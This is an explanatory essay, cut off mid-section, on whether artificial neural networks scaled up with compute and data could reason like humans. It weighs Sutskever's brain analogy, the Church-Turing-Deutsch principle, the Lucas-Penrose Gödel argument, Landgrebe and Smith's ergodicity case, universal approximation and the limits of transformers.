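# Whether scaling compute and data could reproduce human reasoning, and what the brain analogy establishes

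## The argument from the brain, step by step

The argument from the brain starts with the fact that people reason using a network of nerve cells shaped by experience. Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers conclude that an artificial network of simple units could reason too, given enough computing power and data.

Ilya Sutskever gave a short version of the argument in June 2025, when he accepted an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto. He had done his PhD there under the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*. He said the brain is "a biological computer" and asked why "a digital brain" could not "do the same things". He called this his "one sentence summary" of why AI will come to match people, and concluded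 that an AI could learn anything he or anyone in the hall could learn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he left the timing open (three years, five, maybe ten) and relied more on intuition than technical detail. Checking the argument requires filling in that detail, which means defining some terms first.

### Neurons, real and artificial

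A biological neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons. If those signals excite it enough, it fires, sending a burst of electricity down its long fibre, the axon. The burst triggers the release of chemicals onto the next cells at junctions called synapses. Some neurons excite the cells they reach and others inhibit them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) gives the usual figures for a human brain, 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of those connections.

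An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation.

An artificial neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.5 computes the sum (2 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) + (3 × 0.5) = 1.5. Because the sum is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the activation is 1.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 4, the sum drops to −1.5, and ReLU turns it into 0. The negative weight works a little like an inhibitory synapse, and the activation corresponds loosely to a real neuron's firing rate, which can't be negative. Antikythera's *Learning* also explains why the non-linear function is needed. Engineers stack artificial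 neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without something like ReLU in between, a hundred layers could do no more than one.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's error on data. Suppose the neuron above should have produced 2 for its original inputs instead of 1.5, giving a squared error of 0.25. Calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight, and the size of each change is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. A small step changes the weights to 0.52, −0.99 and 0.53, which raises the activation to 1.64 and reduces the squared error to about 0.13. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples. In a network with many layers, training relies on backpropagation, which starts from the error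 at the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The single neuron needed three multiplications and two additions before ReLU, for a total of five FLOP. GPT-3, a model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

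### Where the analogy came from

The artificial neuron began as a theory of the real one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each brain cell acts as a logic device, either on or off, and that a network of such cells can do simple calculations with true and false statements. John von Neumann cited only their paper in the 1945 report that set out the architecture of the digital computer, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that we learn because pathways in the brain strengthen with use and weaken without it. Frank Rosenblatt then built the perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958. It classified punched cards as left or right and adjusted its weights according to whether the answer was correct. Interest faded for lack of computing power and money, then returned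 in the 1980s with the connectionists, who modelled thought as activity in networks of simple units. Hinton and his colleagues published an influential paper on backpropagation in 1986. Many of these people wanted to understand the mind, not build a product. In Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths stresses that psychologists trying to understand human thought made several of the key advances.

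Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, date the end of the classical period to around 2010, when deep networks running on graphics chips took over. Researchers still took ideas from the brain for a few years. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the AI researcher Adam Marblestone describes a 2013 DeepMind system that played Atari games as the high point of this influence. The system borrowed from how the brain rehearses past experience and how dopamine neurons signal reward. By about 2020, he writes, many in the field had decided that simple general methods with massive compute and data beat hand-crafted detail, including detail drawn from biology.

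Not all neuroscientists have accepted the separation between their field and AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience an important driver of AI progress and asked for more investment in research that joins the two. One of those colleagues, Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discussed the fields' common roots and later divergence in the interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte considers the resemblance between modern AI and the brain "mostly conceptual" by now, but adds that the brain is still the only known system that is intelligent in the full, general sense. This is why people keep appealing to the brain as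 an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is possible, whether or not anyone knows how to build another.

### Language models and the scaling hypothesis

The networks in question today are mostly language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer calculates how strongly each pair of words in its input relates, and uses these numbers to combine information from across the text. It tags each word with its position because it has no other way to represent order. To produce an answer, it generates one piece of text, appends it to the input, and runs again. The growing text serves as a working memory. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

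*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay responding to GPT-3, explains why learning to predict text might lead a model to reason. Branwen measures a model's error in bits per character, where each bit amounts to one yes-or-no question still open about the next character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task get to roughly 0.7. He attributes the remaining gap to mistakes such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. A model can only remove these mistakes by getting causes, facts and inferences right, so he argues that predicting better eventually requires it to reason. Branwen admits that before GPT-3 he could neither refute this argument nor quite believe it.

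The scaling hypothesis holds that simple units and simple learning rules, given enough compute and varied enough data, suffice for general intelligence. Branwen distinguished a strong form, which he attributed to Sutskever and others at OpenAI, from a weak form, which he attributed to DeepMind. The strong form holds that researchers need one architecture that scales, such as the transformer. They can then train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak form holds that huge amounts of compute are also needed, but that researchers must still find the right algorithms, more or less replicating a mammalian brain module by module.

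A person can accept the argument from the brain without accepting the strong form. Sutskever may be an example. In late 2024, months before the Toronto speech, he indicated that the earlier scaling principles had reached their limits and that the field needed new approaches.

### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Neural activity produces human reasoning.
2. A computer can carry out what matters in that activity.
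3. An artificial network of feasible size can represent it.
4. Training can find it.
5. Developers can obtain the compute and data that the training needs.

The conclusion is that artificial networks, given enough compute and data, can reason. Sutskever's question covers only steps 1 and 2. All five steps have to hold, and they need quite different kinds of evidence.

The evidence for step 1 comes from neuroscience and medicine. The most important evidence is that an injury, a drug or an electrical current can change what a person is able to work out. A correlation between brain activity and thoughts would not be enough. The step is also partly philosophical, since it rules out any non-physical contribution to reasoning. It leaves open whether reasoning also depends on a body, teachers or a language. Step 5 counts whatever those contribute as part of the data.

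Step 2 depends almost entirely on the meaning of "what matters". A brain is warm and weighs over a kilogram, but presumably a reasoning machine needs neither property. It is much less obvious whether the machine needs the exact timing of each electrical pulse. The theory of computation can establish which processes a computer can carry out, and how precisely. Philosophers still have to answer whether a computer that carries out the process thereby reasons or only simulates something that does.

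"Represent" in step 3 has a technical meaning: some setting of the weights exists with which the network would give the right outputs. This is largely a matter for mathematics. The word "feasible" is there because a proof that some network would do, of whatever size, leaves open whether anyone could build it. (Sutskever has a separate argument for this step, based on how few times a neuron can fire during a quick human judgement.)

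Step 4 is separate because a good setting of the weights can exist without training ever reaching it. The evidence on this step comes mainly from experiments in which researchers train networks and test them on problems that were not in the training data. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, are also relevant. One way this step could fail, which Branwen had worried about, is that a model might spend its whole training learning more and more surface detail and never learn anything abstract. His strong and weak forms of the scaling hypothesis also differ at this step, over how much people must design before training can do the rest.

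Evaluating step 5 requires estimates of how many operations the job takes, what chips and electricity cost, and how much usable data there is. Branwen also once worried that training might require more text than exists. How much compute and data is enough depends partly on the earlier steps, since a better learning method could require less.

### What counts as reasoning

The word "reasoning" in the argument's conclusion is ambiguous. Here it means reaching conclusions through several steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. It must include solving new problems, so that recall alone doesn't count.

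A pupil divides 952 by 7 using long division. Seven goes into 9 once, with 2 left over. She brings down the 5 to make 25, and seven goes into that three times, with 4 left over. She brings down the 2 to make 42, and seven goes into that six times, so the answer is 136. An engineer can build a calculator that gets the same answer without any of these steps. It starts with a rough guess at one seventh, say 0.14, and replaces each guess with twice the guess minus seven times its square. The first round gives 0.1428 and the second gives 0.14285712. The calculator multiplies this by 952 to get 135.99998, which it rounds to 136.

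The calculator matches the pupil's performance on a stated range of tasks, meaning that its answers are as good as hers, but not her process, because it reaches those answers by different internal steps. Outside that range, its performance can fall short of hers. If the question is how many seven-seat taxis 953 people need, the pupil can see that the answer is 137, but the calculator cannot accept that question as input. A classmate who has memorised "952 divided by 7 is 136" matches her on that sum and fails on the next. Someone who saw only the answer to that one sum could not tell the three apart.

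People who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes answering different questions. In the Quanta article, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence", a claim about achieving performance through a different process. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, objects in the same article that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does. Taken literally, his objection is about process, so both men could be right. The choice between performance and process also affects step 2. If the goal is performance, the neural activity that matters is whatever gets from the problem to a good answer, but the steps in between also matter if the goal is to match the process.

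Whether a thinker is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is another separate question. Nobody supposes that the calculator feels anything when it divides, but its answer of 136 is still correct. The Transmitter essay that mentions von Neumann's report also separates intelligence from consciousness. It concludes that intelligence is not exclusive to brains, but argues that most current theories of consciousness would seem to rule out sentience in AI on conventional digital computers.

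## Whether a computer could do what a brain does

People usually defend steps 1 and 2 together, with an argument from physics. The brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to physical laws. A computer can simulate any such system by calculating those changes, so a computer can do what a brain does.

Step 1 meets little opposition, even from people who reject the conclusion. The physicist Roger Penrose (1990) denies that computation can capture human understanding, but he takes minds to be features of brain activity that depend on the same laws as inanimate objects. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also dispute the claim about computers, but they describe their own position as a version of strict materialism.

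Simulating a system means repeatedly calculating its next state from its present one. Suppose the voltage across a neuron's membrane is 20 millivolts above its resting level and leaks away at a rate of 10% per millisecond. A program that works in one-millisecond steps subtracts a tenth and gets 18.00 after the first step. The true figure is 18.10, because the leak slows continuously as the voltage falls. With ten steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the program gets 18.09, and smaller steps bring it closer. The equations for real neurons are much more complicated, and the argument holds only if the same procedure works for everything in the brain that matters to reasoning.

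### Church, Turing and Deutsch

The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that leads to the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could follow with only paper and pencil and without any insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. People often cite the thesis as proof that a computer can simulate anything, including a brain, but it is only about effective methods.

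According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a "computer" in 1936 was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing's machine was an idealised version of that person. The thesis is therefore about procedures that a clerk could follow. Whether a clerk could work out on paper what neurons do is a separate question. The philosopher John Searle overlooked this in 1992, when he wrote that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a computer can simulate the brain. The encyclopedia objects that Church's and Turing's reasons for their thesis do not support a claim about physical systems.

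In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the best-known attempts to derive computationalism, the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities, from the Church–Turing thesis, and found them unsound. Computationalism is also a stronger claim than the argument from physics requires. Simulating a brain on a computer wouldn't show that the brain works by computing, just as simulating a storm doesn't show that the storm does.

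The argument does need a claim that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the simulation from the system. The claim, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is a conjecture about physics, and Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. A device that computes things no Turing machine can is logically possible, so whether one could be built depends on physics. Even an ordinary calculator works only because the laws of physics happen to permit a physical model of addition.

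A Turing machine can't meet Deutsch's standard if classical physics is true. The voltage in a classical neuron could be any real number, and there are more real numbers than finite inputs that could be written on a tape. Deutsch instead proposed a universal quantum computer, which he argued could simulate every finite physical system. It computes only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, although it does some tasks faster.

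A simulation of a brain does not need to be perfect. Under the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, a weaker relative of Deutsch's principle, a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy, as in the voltage example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats even this as an open question. Physical randomness might be a counterexample. In 1981 Pour-El and Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and then evolve in a way that violates the thesis, but it is still unclear whether such a starting state can occur in nature.

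Neither possibility has much to do with brains in particular. Reasoning also seems to tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy. A simulated brain that diverged from the original within a second, because of a rounding error or a random event, might still divide 952 by 7 correctly. The pupil herself can get the right answer on two different days, though her neurons are unlikely to fire in exactly the same pattern. Step 2 therefore rests on a plausible conjecture.

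### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to refute step 2 comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statements unproved. He constructed a statement, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A system that proved G would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G, which means G is true.

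The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

1. A machine has a finite stock of operations and starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system. The arithmetical truths it can produce are that system's theorems.
2. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a statement G that is true but that it cannot prove.
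3. So the machine cannot produce G as a truth.
4. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the machine is not an adequate model of her mind, and neither is any other machine.

Adding the Gödel sentence G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas needed only one difference between minds and machines, and he wasn't claiming that minds are superior.

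The problem is in premise 4. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. Since the system is supposed to be a model of her own mind, she has to know that she is consistent herself. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she can't prove hers.

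She might also be inconsistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put both objections to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared. The encyclopedia also gives an example of mathematicians going wrong together. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one exposed the error for 11 years.

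Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people drop a contradiction when they notice it. This doesn't address contradictions that nobody has noticed. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of ordinary mathematical thinking until it turned out to be inconsistent. He later added that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but that wouldn't show that we are consistent.

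In 1994 Penrose offered a new version of the argument. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures all her reasoning. She can then see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion using only F and the added statement, so F′ can prove its own Gödel statement, which is impossible if F′ is sound. From this contradiction Penrose concluded that no formal system captures all her reasoning.

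The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument more interesting than the one most of Penrose's critics had attacked, but he still rejected it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he mainly disputed the claim that the mathematician knows her reasoning is sound, which he tried to show is self-contradictory. If Chalmers is right, the contradiction may come from that claim rather than from F. In his defence, Penrose argued that ordinary slips don't count, since mathematicians can correct them, and that only "unassailable" truths matter. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought the notion of "unassailable" truth was too vague.

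Premise 1 is also open to attack. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* points out that the operations that simulate a brain need not resemble a proof of what the person believes. A program could calculate the voltages of billions of neurons until the simulated mathematician became convinced that G is true, without ever deriving G from axioms of arithmetic.

If Lucas were right, AI would be little affected in practice. He accepted that engineers could build a machine to simulate any piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects. He denied only that one machine could do everything a mind can. Penrose's version would matter more, because he inferred from it that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and on physics that no computer can reproduce. Critics doubt that quantum effects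 can have much influence in tissue as warm and floppy as the brain. Chalmers and McDermott add that without the Gödel argument there is little reason to believe the physics Penrose proposes.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they restated the case in October 2026. Their argument doesn't depend on new physics. They say that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behaviour.

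They hold that a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system in a technical sense. Its parts depend on one another, it never settles into equilibrium, and its behaviour varies with context. Even the set of states open to it, its phase space, isn't stable. In their view mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program will reproduce abilities like open-ended conversation or adapting to a new situation.

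The central formal concept in their case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that could have occurred. That is, for a quantity X that changes over time, the time average (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t)dt approaches the expected value E[X] as T grows. For example, rolling one fair die a million times gives an average close to 3.5, and so does rolling a million fair dice once.

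Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 has either £150 or £60 after one round, an average of £105, so the average over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, a typical decline of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, she has about 52 pence left, while the average over all possible players is over £13,000 because a few of them win enormous amounts.

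Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training lowers a system's average error on a sample of examples, but developers want a low error on the cases it will meet later. Low training error is a good guide to later error if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. If the world keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, low training error does not guarantee low error on them. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human intelligence and its surroundings always produce such cases, because both are non-ergodic.

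The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multipliers and a coin toss describe it completely, so non-ergodicity doesn't by itself make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on this claimed lack of regularity, which the gamble can't establish.

Non-ergodicity is also different from a changing distribution. Someone who draws one coin from a bag of differently weighted coins, then tosses only that coin forever, produces a non-ergodic process even though the distribution never changes. A learner who watches that one coin learns nothing about the others, but a learner with records from thousands of draws can learn about the whole bag. Language models train on text from a great many people, which is more like having records from many draws. Showing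 that success isn't guaranteed is also much weaker than showing that it is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith also give three direct replies to the argument from physics. First, they correctly point out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is only a conjecture.

Landgrebe and Smith's second reply is stronger. Under Deutsch's principle, a simulation is possible given the system's equations and its starting state. For a brain described at the quantum level, someone would have to specify the Hamiltonian (the mathematical expression for its energy, which fixes how its state changes) and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings. Nobody can measure all that. This seems a decisive objection to copying a brain particle by particle with any foreseeable technology. It is less clear that a copy needs that much detail, since engineers simulate the air flowing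 over a wing without tracking its molecules. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, and cite the harm that disease and intoxication do to thinking. That harm shows that some disruptions matter, but most of the detail could still be irrelevant.

The third reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory and wouldn't predict an open environment. That standard is too high, because a person also follows a single trajectory and can't predict an open environment.

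A more basic question is whether a trained network has to model the brain at all. The calculator that divides by seven from a rough guess contains no model of the pupil, and it gets her answer. If the aim is to match performance, a network only has to succeed at the tasks. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that in a conversation the task itself consists of dealing with a complex system, so some model of people is unavoidable. But that model can be partial. They accept that language models are computable partial models, for instance of mostly correct syntax, and they call them very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. How far partial models can go is something to find out by testing them. (They also attack the benchmarks commonly used for this, while conceding that bad tests are no evidence of impossibility.)

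Landgrebe and Smith's account of the brain raises a second difficulty, which is how brains cope with an open world if learning from the past can't prepare a system for one. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. Perhaps they only mean that nobody has rehearsed the particular situation. On their own materialist view, though, the brain is a physical system shaped by past evolution and experience. So a system with only the past to draw on can cope with new situations, at least as well as people do.

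The obstacle must then be obtaining such a system. Evolution produced one without an explicit mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith would say that training can't do the same, since they doubt that optimisation will ever find the huge implicit models required. They may be right, but that is an objection to step 4. They concede step 2, since they accept that everything they claim is compatible with it being possible in principle to simulate a brain.

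### Copying a brain and training a network

If the argument from physics is sound, a program that simulates a person's brain can reason as well as that person. To build it, someone would have to measure the brain in enough detail and write down the equations that govern it. Nobody would have to train the program to reason, because the person has already done the learning.

The program might still be useless in practice. An ordinary computer needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to store the quantum state of n two-state particles, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers for only 300 particles. A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem but would still need the measurements. Simulating neurons would take far less computation, but the argument from physics doesn't establish whether that level is detailed enough.

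A developer can train a language model without copying anyone's brain, and the resulting network need not resemble one. The possibility of a brain simulation therefore doesn't show that steps 3, 4 and 5 hold for such a network. And if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever obtain a model of a whole brain, the developer can still train the network, because training doesn't require such a model.

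## Whether an artificial network can represent human reasoning

The mathematical theorem that people often cite as proof of step 3 shows that some setting of the weights would give the right outputs, but only if the network can be as large as necessary.

### The universal approximation theorem

Several mathematicians proved versions of the universal approximation theorem around 1989. It applies to a network with a single layer of N artificial neurons between the inputs and the output. Neuron number i has weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum before applying the non-linear function σ. For inputs x, the network adds up the activations, each multiplied by an output weight aᵢ:

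F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let ε be any error above zero. By the theorem, some N and some setting of the weights and biases give |F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the set.

A network with only one input shows why. A ReLU neuron can output zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line, so each neuron adds one bend to the network's output. Ten neurons can produce ten joined straight pieces, enough to approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025. Twenty neurons reduce the error to a quarter of that.

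*A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, Sutskever's January 2015 guest post on the blog of the machine learning researcher Yisong Yue, describes the crudest way for a network to represent any function. The network has a separate neuron for each possible input, which responds only to that input. The number of neurons needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. A picture made of 20 by 20 black or white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, so the network would need about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ neurons, far more than the around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

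Such a network is a lookup table, which stores answers instead of working them out. Many functions need far fewer neurons than a lookup table would, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that human reasoning is one of them. It also doesn't show how to find the weights, which step 4 covers. Finally, the theorem applies only to inputs of a fixed size, so it leaves open whether one network could handle problems of every length.

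### Layers as steps of a computation

Sutskever's argument that much smaller networks would be enough starts from the fact that neurons can carry out logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which makes it an AND gate. Engineers build computers out of gates like this. A network can therefore carry out any algorithm if it has enough layers, roughly one for each time step.

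A neuron can also check whether at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on, which a simple logic gate can't do, so a network of neurons can use fewer layers than a circuit of simple gates. For example, a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and a modest number of neurons can sort N numbers of N bits each. Sutskever found this so surprising that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, which it learned easily.

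These results help when someone already knows an efficient algorithm for the task. Nobody has written down the algorithm people use to recognise a face, let alone the one they use to reason. For tasks like these, Sutskever based his argument on the brain.

### The ten-layer argument

His argument runs:

1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. A person can recognise an object in about 0.1 seconds.
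3. In that time, her neurons can fire only about 10 times in sequence.
4. One layer of an artificial network can do the work of one round of firing.
5. So a large network with 10 layers can recognise the object, if its weights have the right values.

The brain also gives an upper bound on the network's size. In the worst case, each layer would need a copy of the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Since the same brain operates in every round, all ten layers could share the same weights. The network would then need 100 trillion different weights, about 570 times as many as GPT-3 has but far fewer than 10¹²⁰. At two bytes each, they would take up 200 terabytes. Sutskever called this kind of bound "super-pessimistic". If biological neurons are noisy, for instance, the brain may use many of them for an operation that one artificial neuron can do.

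If the argument is sound, it also applies to rare skills. Sutskever wrote that if even one person can do a very complex task in a fraction of a second, this is highly convincing evidence that a large deep network could do it.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Sutskever himself added that the conclusion is "not scientific fact", because real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less powerful. The argument is titled "The Deep Learning Hypothesis" in Guerzhoy and Sutskever's *Overview*, the slides for a 2016 university course, and Sutskever used it again in a 2024 NeurIPS talk. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, objected that he was treating an artificial neuron as computationally equivalent to a biological one.

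The critic is right that the argument as stated needs this assumption, but a weaker one is enough. If imitating one biological neuron takes a small network of five layers, the ten-layer network becomes a fifty-layer network with more neurons, which is still feasible. The argument fails only if imitating a neuron takes an enormous network, or if what the brain does in a split second depends on something other than signals between neurons.

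The figure of ten steps is also rough, because a signal can pass from one neuron to the next in less time than the interval between firings at a neuron's top rate. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, 20 fit into 0.1 seconds. This changes the number of layers but not the conclusion.

### The hundred-step limit

Sutskever told the interviewer David Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015), that he had seen the argument in a paper from the early 1980s. He was probably thinking of *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. They observed that neurons take a few milliseconds per operation, while people complete complex behaviour in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must produce that behaviour in under a hundred time steps.

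Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) noted in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. Feldman argued that if the brain needs only a hundred steps, it must be doing a great many things at once, and a theory of vision that requires a million steps in a row can't be right. Sutskever used the same arithmetic to conclude that an artificial network with few layers should be enough.

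According to Chater and Oaksford, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticized connectionism, replied that the limit rules out only an absurd hypothesis about how the brain implements a cognitive architecture. Their reply is about which theory of the mind is correct, so it doesn't affect Sutskever's conclusion, which depends only on the number of neural steps.

Some evidence suggests that Sutskever was right about perception. He told Beyer that his belief in the argument led him to work with Alex Krizhevsky on image recognition. The network they built with Hinton had eight layers of adjustable weights and won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin.

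### Twenty minutes of thought

In the interview, Sutskever applied the argument only to perception, and it doesn't carry over easily to reasoning. At 100 neural steps a second, ten seconds of long division allows 1,000 steps, and twenty minutes of thinking about a problem allows 120,000. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which by this count corresponds to just under a second of thought.

A network with 120,000 layers would be very hard to train. The brain does without that many layers by reusing the same neurons, with each round starting from where the last one ended. An artificial network can do the same if its output goes back in as input. Sutskever expected something like this in 2015. He told Beyer that depth is "the sequential part" of a network and the source of its power, and that models able to do more sequential computation should be more successful still.

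A network would not need the loop if it could always compress a long chain of reasoning into a few layers. It can do this for some problems, but whether it can do it for all of them is a question about circuits.

### What one pass through a transformer can't do

A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten words long or ten thousand. In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed how this fixed depth limits what a transformer can compute before it produces any output.

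They compared transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, much like the neuron that checks for 50 out of 100. A circuit connects such gates without loops, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

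Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. Within a layer, the transformer processes all the words in parallel, mainly by computing weighted averages. Threshold circuits can add up a long list of numbers in a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers of gates can reproduce each transformer layer. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the transformer's internal calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This covers real models, which use a fixed number of digits.

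One simple task, composing permutations, probably lies outside TC⁰. Someone is given five objects in a row and a list of shuffles, and has to work out the final order. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can compose lists of every length correctly in a single pass.

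For example, the row starts as ABCDE, and four shuffles swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5. A network that has to answer in one pass can merge the first two shuffles and the last two at the same time. The first pair becomes a single rearrangement that moves the objects in positions 2, 3 and 1 to positions 1, 2 and 3. The second pair becomes one that swaps positions 1 and 5 and swaps positions 3 and 4. In the next round, the network merges these two rearrangements and applies the result to the row, which gives ECDAB.

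Four shuffles take two rounds of merging, 1,024 shuffles take 10, and about a million take 20. The number of rounds rises slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers will still have too few for a long enough list. This is not much of a restriction in practice, because a transformer with a few dozen layers could have weights that handle any list a person is likely to write.

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One is finding the value of the last line in a long list of instructions where each line combines the results of two earlier lines, as in "line 90 is true if line 88 is true and line 41 is false". Computer scientists believe that, in the worst case, no circuit of reasonable size can do this without many layers. Reasoning requires something close to this, since its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

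People have this limit too. A person who only glances at a list of a thousand shuffles can't give the answer. She has to go through the list, which a language model can also do.

### What chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought can apply the shuffles one at a time, writing BACDE after the first, BCADE after the second, BCDAE after the third and ECDAB after the fourth. At each step, it only has to read the latest arrangement, find the next shuffle and apply it. Each step takes the same few layers however long the list is, and only the amount of text grows.

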